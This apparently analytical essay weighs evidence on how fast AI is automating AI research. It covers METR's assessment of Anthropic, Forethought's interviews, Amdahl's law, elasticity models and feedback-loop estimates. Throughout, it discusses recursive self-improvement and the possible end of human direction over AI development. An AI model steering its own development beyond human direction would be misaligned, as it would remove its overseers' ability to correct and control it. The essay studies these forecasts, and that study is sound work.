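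Todd extrapolates from a shorter trend. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August 2026. Many curves pass through those two figures, and the table extends three of them, taking the first figure as 1%.

| Curve | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 51% | 76% |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | 40% | 40% |

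Growth at a constant percentage rate would have brought the share to 100% by about November 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. More readings between February and August could help choose among the remaining curves, but only later readings could reveal a ceiling.

If the ratings are sound, the rise shows that Claude can go from working under close human direction to leading a large share of the work within months. It doesn't show when human direction will end, because people still request and supervise the tasks that Claude leads. Even if that share reached 100%, Claude would be leading all of the work under human direction.

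The last step of this argument depends on AL5, the top level of the index, which was still empty in August. Anyone forecasting full automation therefore has to assume that AL5 will fill up much as the level below it did, and there is no trend yet to test that assumption against. Even if a high share of the work reached AL5, people could still be making the few choices that matter most, since direction is a small part of the work.

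The case for a short stage is therefore stronger than the case for any particular date. People who expect the stage to last dispute more than the dates, however:

- Judgment may require a new idea about how to build models, so more of today's training might not produce it.
- Agents cannot speed up research much if their experiments have to wait for compute.
- Real work is messier than benchmarks, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task AI handles inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than forecasts predicted.
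- Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it justifies such large changes in the forecasts.
- Governments or companies may deliberately slow development, which the AI Futures Project's dates exclude by assumption.

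## The case that people and compute will keep limiting the pace

People who doubt the fast forecasts also disagree with one another. Some doubt that AI will take over most of the work of AI development. Others accept that it will, and that this has already started, but deny that AI will go on to choose the direction or that progress will accelerate uncontrollably. This second group could agree with everything Anthropic wrote about human-directed automation and still not expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

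At CSET's workshop in July 2025, participants kept talking past one another because they pictured automation differently. Besides a runaway loop, Toner and colleagues describe three ways it could go:

- In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the research, but each gain yields too little further progress, and capabilities level off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI takes over jobs such as coding and running experiments but not others, such as inventing whole research programmes or operating data centres. Those set the pace, and people stay closely involved.
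- In an "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very fast, with people still at the centre of it.

Human-directed automation could last for many years if the tasks left to people limit overall progress (Amdahl's law) or if new tasks for people keep appearing (an expanding pie). Those who doubt it will arrive at all can argue that the tasks AI is taking over now are unusually easy to define and check, so fast progress on them only brings developers to the next obstacle sooner. This argument was more plausible when the workshop met, before Anthropic's agents had designed and run every experiment in a research project. Most sceptics who have written since then accept the scenario but dispute its consequences.

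### Weak and strong recursion

In a July 2026 note for METR, two staff members blamed much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement on differing definitions. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional that November, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, proposed a way to sort out the definitions.

In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. Ball thinks this is normal in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as he knows. Even people don't do it, since each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design its children's brains.

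METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks". Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, following objectives that managers and executives have chosen. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost none of strong recursion.

METR's phrase "well-specified" is only weak evidence on this question. It describes the tasks at which Anthropic's models are improving, and they could improve at those tasks no matter who planned the research. The empty top level of Anthropic's automation index is more relevant.

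Human-directed automation is weak recursion on a very large scale. People do the planning, but that doesn't determine how fast progress will be. Ball thinks weak recursion could raise capabilities faster over the next year or so than anything has so far, and he thinks it is limited by the capital that companies can raise. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Ball points out that agents also need compute to write code, design experiments and generate data, and every frontier laboratory has bought far more compute.

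The historical comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because iron could never do the smith's job, whereas an agent that designs experiments already does some of the planning that would count towards strong recursion. We cannot infer from the history of railways whether such an agent will learn to do the rest.

### Why more thinking does not supply chips

Researchers usually can't work out on paper whether an idea will improve a model. They have to train something and see, which takes chips and time. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has agents prepare fifty variants of her method by Wednesday, but her share of the cluster can run only five a week. Better agents might pick a better five to test, but thinking longer won't let them run more than five. The agents need chips too, so a laboratory that is short of compute may have to run fewer experiments in order to run more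 agents.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research nonprofit Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme version of this problem. It asked them to imagine a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, which have the employee's skills and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much mental labour. In this scenario, the copies run on extra chips, and compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate.

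The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how soon the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The last column below follows from the one before it.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Ordinary progress, and how long it would take | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
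| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months | About 3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 over the longer period |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 over the longer period |

Nobody came close to 900. Most said the main reason was how long experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another expected quick gains from the easy improvements, then diminishing returns unless compute grew too.

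A twentyfold speed-up is still enormous, and even a doubling would fit ten years of progress into five. Progress that is "bounded" in this sense could be much faster than anything governments or companies have had to deal with.

In this set-up, the copies do everything, including choosing the projects, so a company whose people still choose them should expect a smaller speed-up. But the copies never become better researchers than the people they replaced. Better researchers could learn more from each experiment, which could make the speed-up larger. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. It also interviewed them in March 2024, before agents could do much of this work.

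### Getting more from the same chips

Compute limits how many experiments researchers can run more than it limits how much they learn from them. The interviewees thought tireless AI copies could watch every run, stop the hopeless ones early and remove subtle bugs. One also counted as a bug any experiment whose question the researcher later realises was misguided, and thought avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal.

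The researchers disagreed about the size of these savings. Their estimates of how much eliminating bugs would speed up experimental work ranged from 5% to fivefold. One researcher expected better allocation of people and chips to make a project 5% faster, while another expected it to make a project 10 to 100 times faster. So even people who agree that compute is the bottleneck may disagree widely about how fast a laboratory could go.

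Agents could also do more testing on small models, but some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that relied only on small experiments could have abandoned the method.

Other work needs little compute. Examples are scaffolding (the instructions and tools that developers build around a model) and fine-tuning (a short extra round of training for a particular purpose). One researcher thought a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did.

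Some of these gains, such as those from removing bugs, can happen only once. Better training methods can keep producing gains, since they let researchers run the same test on fewer chips and use the freed chips to look for the next improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software gains have probably outpaced the growth in research effort needed to sustain them, in which case the loop could grow. But it measures effort by the number of human researchers, and compute grew over the same years, so some of the progress it attributes to researchers may have come from chips.

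Finally, a company could buy more chips with money its agents earn, but how many it could buy would depend on the supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. This was possible partly because the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily adapt them. Some advantages of this kind will run out. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If that continues while the supply of chips grows more slowly, compute will become a tighter limit than it is today.

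### Fifteen minutes without help

In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with charts that the laboratories had published about themselves. He expects rapid progress but not a runaway loop.

OpenAI's chart shows that its models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that, over the first seven months of the year, the models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was much like the rest of the period. Based on public benchmarks, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long.

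In November, Naam updated the comparison with new data. He estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from using different baselines. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the benchmarks would overstate task length by three or four times. That is about two doublings, which would mean a delay of eight months at the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon. Naam's case therefore depends much more on his other claim, that task length inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than on the benchmarks.

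That claim is hard to check, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder problems. A one-hour task in October could be much harder for an AI system than a one-hour task in January, so the success rate could stay level while the models improved. Naam's figures for November allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Correcting for a gradual change in what people choose to delegate would be much harder.

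The charts also measure only work done without human help, which people would still provide under human-directed automation. An agent that needs one correction during a four-hour task fails by this measure, but it may still have saved its user most of an afternoon. Naam's evidence therefore counts against a quick end to human direction, but hardly against human-directed automation itself. He expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

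Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This seems to support the compute argument, since we would expect such a gap if agents were waiting for chips. But the gap would also appear if agents used most of their tokens on coding and monitoring, or if the experiments had become larger. Counting experiments also can't show whether they had become more informative.

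### Why laboratories did not simply hire more engineers

Another objection is that progress is limited by compute and the judgment of a few senior researchers, rather than by execution. The leading AI companies have enormous budgets, so if a shortage of people to write code and run experiments were holding them back, they could have hired enough to fix it. On this view, engineers are hardly in short supply, so agents that do their work won't help much.

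This leaves out the cost of engineers. A company stops hiring when the next engineer would add less value than she costs, and that can happen while engineering is still slowing everything down. Agents are cheaper. Even at the prices outside customers pay, the computing OpenAI's median researcher uses in a year probably costs less than one more engineer.

Hiring more engineers also does little to speed up a job whose steps depend on one another. When training runs crash, someone has to guess the cause, test that guess, and use the result to make a better one, and ten engineers can't do that in a tenth of the time. One fast agent can get through the steps sooner, as Claude did with Anthropic's crashing training jobs.

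One of Forethought's interviewees noted that adding engineers can slow a project down because they create work for each other, such as reviewing one another's code. Copies of a model all start with the same knowledge, but they also have coordination problems. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments that compared single agents with teams. On financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each action changes the conditions for the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

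Debugging and research often resemble the Minecraft tasks, because each result determines what to try next. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this sort of friction will keep progress bounded even after models become central to AI development, and that repetition and waste will increase as laboratories add agents and compute.

One counterexample is OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents, working simultaneously over 88 hours, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that we cannot tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. In the clearest experiments he found, the gains from adding agents to a hard problem shrink quickly and may stop. He accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent, and a laboratory has many such jobs.

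The hiring argument therefore looks weak when applied to one fast, cheap agent, but much stronger as an objection to the idea that a million such agents could produce a million times as much research for a company.

### Tests that take place in the world

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks the sceptics will soon be surprised, as people were by AI's progress in mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He argues that AI systems improved so fast because developers could check their answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice, and that developers can do the same for AI research.

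But checking a formal proof takes almost no compute, whereas checking an idea about training large models may require training one. Practice at AI research therefore uses up scarce compute, except where small experiments are a good enough guide. Patel's comparison works best for research that takes little compute to test.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect an AI to start producing better and better AIs by itself. He said the AI would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test everything exhaustively in real-world settings.

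The point about training seems weakest, since agents already work on training methods. Better hardware takes longer to develop, but a laboratory can improve its software for some time on the chips it has. Real-world testing would be the hardest to speed up. One of Forethought's interviewees said that in fields such as robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, progress has to wait for physical data, no matter how much thinking is available. However, a model needs little such data if its only job is to help build the next model.

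AI could automate AI research and remain much less capable in other fields. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected this, because a model might need large amounts of data from each new field to do much in it. Others found it obvious that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but doubts that a general superintelligence would soon follow. He notes that AI companies have narrowed their efforts to coding and AI research in recent years.

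New evidence may not bring the two sides together. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic can see a limit to its general intelligence, while an optimist can blame the software tools and expect them to improve. Toner and colleagues suggest records that would be harder to explain away. One is how a company divides its compute between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI. This would show how far its leaders trust AI judgment with a scarce resource. Another is the list of tasks that researchers do themselves. If new tasks keep appearing on it as agents take over the old ones, the total range of research work is growing.

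## How much faster research goes when only direction stays human

If agents take over all of the execution and people keep only direction, simple arithmetic limits how much faster research can go. The limits depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, and people who disagree about the pace of AI development often assume different values for them.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, published his argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies just as well to a research project. In a project that used to need 100 days of work, with each step waiting for the one before, people might keep 5 of those days for direction and hand the other 95 to agents.

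| Speed of agents relative to people | Days of direction | Days of execution | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 5 | 95 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

To get the general formula, let *h* be the share of the work left to people and *s* the speed-up of the rest. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its old time, so:

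speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, so a hundredfold speed-up requires people to do at most 1% of the work, and a thousandfold speed-up at most 0.1%. Those figures assume that agents finish their part instantly. If agents are 100 times as fast as people, a human share of 1% gives a speed-up of only about 50.

Once agents are fast, making them faster does little to shorten a project. In the third row of the table, the five days of direction take up 84% of the total time. Infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up from 16.8 to 20, whereas halving the time spent on direction would raise it to nearly 29. Anthropic's guess that direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work leaves a wide range of possible limits, from a speed-up of 100 if the fraction is 1% to about 11 if it is 9%.

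The human share also includes any other work people still do. Anthropic has found that human code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. If review took another five days in the example, the maximum speedup from agents would fall from 20 times to 10.

### Directing many projects at once

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work done in sequence. That describes one project well, but it is a poor description of a researcher who can start a second project while agents work on the first.

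Suppose her agents are ten times as fast as people. If she always has another project ready, she can finish one every five working days, which is 20 times her old rate. She needs only about three under way at any time. But each project still takes 14.5 days, so research in which every project builds on the last goes only 6.9 times as fast. Running projects in parallel lets her reach the limit of 20 with slower agents, but it doesn't raise the limit, because every project still needs five days of her time.

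She could instead make each project bigger. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people can use extra processors to do more work in the same time. In the example, agents working 100 times as fast for 95 days would do 9,500 days' worth of execution from five days of direction. That is about 95 times the work in the original project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies both laws to work with AI, suggests that the extra work will be routine, with little exploration of new ideas.

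Extra routine work can quickly lose its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. An agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress nearly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. A single run on one problem is weak evidence about research in general, but 95 times as much work could easily produce far less than 95 times as much progress.

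### Adding experiment compute

So far the agents have had all the chips they need. Suppose instead that agents multiply a laboratory's total labour by 16.8, as in the example, while its experiment compute stays the same. The effect on research depends on how well labour can replace compute, for instance by designing better experiments that need fewer chips.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its use of the second input relative to the first. At zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Higher values mean easier substitution.

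An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula. With equal weights, research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Each doubling of labour raises output by 41%, however scarce compute has become. The square root of 16.8 is about 4.1, so 16.8 times as much labour with the same compute makes research about 4.1 times as fast.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes it harder to replace one input with the other. With equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, which is 1 / (0.5/16.8 + 0.5/1), or about 1.9. This is Amdahl's law again, with half of the process still running at its old speed. Both formulas belong to the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) family, which also gives the other rows of this table.

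| Elasticity between labour and compute | Labour up 16.8 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.1 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 8.9 | No limit |

These inputs are illustrative, and the equal weights are used for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With a weight of one third on labour, the values in the middle two rows fall to 1.5 and 2.6. A real laboratory would also keep buying chips.

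The formulas at least give plausible speedups. For 900 times as much labour, they give a speedup of 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 30 times under Cobb-Douglas. Nearly all the estimates from Forethought's five interviewees fall between those figures.

The one serious attempt to measure the elasticity produced two incompatible estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) first used a simple model and found that labour and compute replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments near the scale of frontier models, the estimate fell to about zero. Compute might not hold back a laboratory full of agents at all if the first estimate is right, but if the second is right, 16.8 times as much labour would achieve nothing without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on research compute and wages,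 and in a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues they call these findings inconclusive.

### A slow company, a normal one and an automated one

Without good measurements, people rely on intuition. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to try to turn intuitions about the effects of less labour into intuitions about the effects of more. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

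| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Like the median at a frontier company | Like a frontier company that expanded quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

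AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for a year. The researchers get 50 years of working time, but for each of those years they have only a fiftieth of the computing that the company's chips can do in a calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The writer guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the writer's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would barely outpace NormalCorp has to explain why losing labour would affect progress so much more than gaining it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the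 same argument more briefly, saying that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

Staff grows 50-fold on the second step, compared with fivefold on the first. The larger increase allows for large groups duplicating work and getting in each other's way. Economists often describe this effect with an exponent. With an exponent of 0.7, five times as many people do 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as much work. The thought experiment uses roughly that exponent for the step up to 4,000 people and a much lower one, 0.3, for the step up to 200,000. Since 50^0.3 is about 3.2, the extra staff multiply output by about the same factor on each step.

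If we ignore differences in quality, SlowCorp has about 1/154 of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much as NormalCorp. Under Cobb-Douglas, SlowCorp makes about a twelfth of NormalCorp's progress and AutomatedCorp makes about 13 times NormalCorp's, so slowing down and speeding up change progress by similar factors. With an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp makes 1/78 of NormalCorp's progress, but AutomatedCorp makes only twice NormalCorp's. The argument is vulnerable here, because the intuition that SlowCorp would do badly is compatible with either a large or a small speedup for AutomatedCorp.

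The writer considers this objection using the example of wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but one with 100 times its usual water would grow hardly any more. The writer replies that AI research has probably not reached such a point, since researchers' compute has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless for lack of labour. A civilisation of slower researchers could also make the wheat argument, and they would be wrong to conclude that researchers as fast as ours wouldn't help.

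Critics who commented on the essay had several answers:

- **Large experiments may be the bottleneck.** Compute has grown, but so have frontier models, so the number of experiments near the frontier has not grown nearly as much. The writer replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, at the cost of perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress.
- **SlowCorp is badly adapted to its situation.** It has 625,000 chips per researcher and working methods that developed around a very different ratio. A company that had always lived with so few people would have automated its experiments long ago. The commenter who raised this found such a company too hard to imagine for the comparison to be useful.
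- **More groups may find the same things.** A thousand research groups might discover the same 20 insights 50 times over. The commenter who made this point accepted most of the argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one.

The objection about large experiments seems the strongest, because it gives a specific reason why the history of compute might not apply. It also resembles the assumption that brought Whitfill and Wu's estimate down to zero.

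AutomatedCorp has no people in charge, so its speed-up is too high an estimate for human-directed automation. If people still did 5% of each project at their old speed, agents that worked 50 times as fast would make the whole project only 14.5 times as fast. AutomatedCorp would do 14.5 years of research instead of 50.

### Research as a collection of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a more general way to account for the work that people keep. He divides research into tasks. The speed of progress on a given budget then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good machines are at them, and how badly a weak task holds back the others. Jones's main examples use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, roughly the median in a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific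 and technological fields.

In those examples, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending. Making them infinitely good at their existing tasks would speed up progress only 2.25 times. Handing them every human task without making them any better would also give 2.25. Large gains need both:

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Most that progress can speed up |
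|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of today's human tasks, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 80%, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones concludes that automating many tasks matters more than doing a few extremely well. He notes that inverting one large matrix would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

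The factor of 225 is far higher than the speed-up of 10 that Amdahl's law allows when people keep 10% of the work. Jones assumes the laboratory can move its whole budget to the remaining human tasks. It then spends 1.5 times as much on people, who have a tenth as many tasks, so each task gets 15 times as much human work. Abundant AI output also partly makes up for scarce human work, which adds another factor of 15. For example, a laboratory might run all five candidate experiments because that is cheaper than having a senior researcher pick one.

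Small differences in this elasticity greatly change how much AI research can speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a ceiling on the speedup that depends only on the human share of tasks and the elasticity between tasks. If people keep 5% of the tasks, the ceiling is 20 times at an elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law, 400 times at 0.5, and roughly 2,200 times at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

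A laboratory would get close to these ceilings only with almost unlimited AI labour. If agents supplied 100 times as much labour as the human staff, Tadepalli's model would give a speed-up in research effort of about 87 at an elasticity of 0.5, far below the ceiling of 400. Both models also assume that people are equally productive at every task, so an engineer whose coding is automated can move to setting research directions without becoming less productive. If setting direction depends on rare judgment, that assumption is doubtful, and so is Jones's assumption that a company can hire more people at current wages. The lower ceilings therefore seem more realistic for human-directed automation.

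Jones's large numbers are also probably too high as forecasts for AI companies. He expects the largest gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics, and modest gains where experiments are a large part of it, as they are in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

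### Whether the gains could sustain themselves

A one-off speed-up doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating, because research gets harder. Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research is getting stronger or weaker.

The feedback loop between AI research and AI capabilities has three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and more capable models add to research effort. If the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1, progress can keep accelerating without additional people or chips.

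The efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year, so the estimated strength of the first link is 1. To estimate the second, the economists compared models' training compute with their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their estimate implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

They had almost no direct evidence for the third link, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

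They then roughly estimated the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the survey, each point adds about 9% to their productivity. By this estimate, the loop is fading, because a doubling of efficiency would raise research output by less than 50%, while the next doubling needs 100% more.

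The recent figure could be above the 15% threshold, because the 9% is an average over a period in which agents improved a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. But the gain reported in the survey is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research. If labour has half the weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research output, and the average falls to about 4% a point.

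The economists think the return has been rising. They point to OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The lack of a visible speed-up wouldn't rule one out either, because according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

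AI could also accelerate progress for a while and then run out of things it can speed up. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Suppose agents are good at optimising the low-level code that runs on chips but not at designing networks. If that code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its efficiency, and further progress has to come from better network designs.

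Tadepalli reaches a more favourable result by splitting the loop into two conditions. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and each chip has to supply enough additional AI labour. A surplus in one can't offset a shortfall in the other. In his central estimates, the first is 3.45 times the required rate and the second is 1.07 times, so the supply of AI labour is the likelier bottleneck. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, and his model leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of compute.

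### The quantity that matters most

The speed-up depends most on how well labour can replace experiment compute. Suppose agents are 100 times as fast as people, and people cut their share of the work from 5% to 1%. Labour then rises from 16.8 to about 50 times its old level. If compute is fixed and has the same weight as labour, research under Cobb-Douglas goes from 4.1 to 7.1 times its original speed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the cut barely matters, because the speed-up only rises from 1.89 to 1.96 times.

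The same elasticity affects whether the loop can sustain itself. The weaker the substitution, the sooner better agents stop adding much to research effort, which weakens the third link in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Tadepalli found that the largest uncertainty was how fast AI labour becomes cheaper to run, but that result depends on his model leaving out compute for experiments.

A laboratory could measure the elasticity by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling labour would hardly distinguish the two formulas, since one predicts a gain of 41% and the other 33%. With ten times as much labour, they predict 3.2-fold and 1.8-fold speed-ups, which a company might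 be able to tell apart.

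## How much AI has accelerated AI development so far

The formulas predict how much agents should speed up research, but another approach is to check whether models have been improving faster since researchers began to rely on agents. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the difference was due to AI. The evidence for the doubling is fairly good, at least on benchmarks, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker, and much of it is secret.

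### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR could see. Anthropic shared benchmark scores, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on agents, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information altogether. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in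 measuring acceleration often met with METR. They probably saved METR from many mistakes, but they may also have influenced how it interpreted the data.

METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes their finding somewhat more trustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. The published case relies heavily on Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, which may not be what convinced METR. Readers therefore cannot tell how much criticism of the index should weaken METR's conclusion.

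Most of the METR staff on the project share this conclusion, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A figure of 1.3 would mean that Anthropic now makes in a year the progress that used to take almost 16 months, while 3 would mean progress that used to take three years.

### How the index gives a figure of 1.9

A capabilities index has to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's method, which Anthropic adapted, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model gets a higher ability estimate by doing well on harder benchmarks.

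Analysts measure the pace by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting a line that can bend at a chosen point, here October 2025. If the line rises *b* points per year before the bend and *c* points per year after it, the acceleration is *c*/*b*.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post about METR's chart, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year. METR estimates that the slope has increased by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year.

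The result depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. The same recent progress would give an acceleration of 1.45 if Anthropic's models had been gaining 20 points a year before October 2025, and 2.4 if they had been gaining 12. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, in which case the estimate of 1.9 is too high.

The ratio also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points near the top have become easier to earn, perhaps because developers train more directly for the newer benchmarks, the ratio overstates the acceleration.

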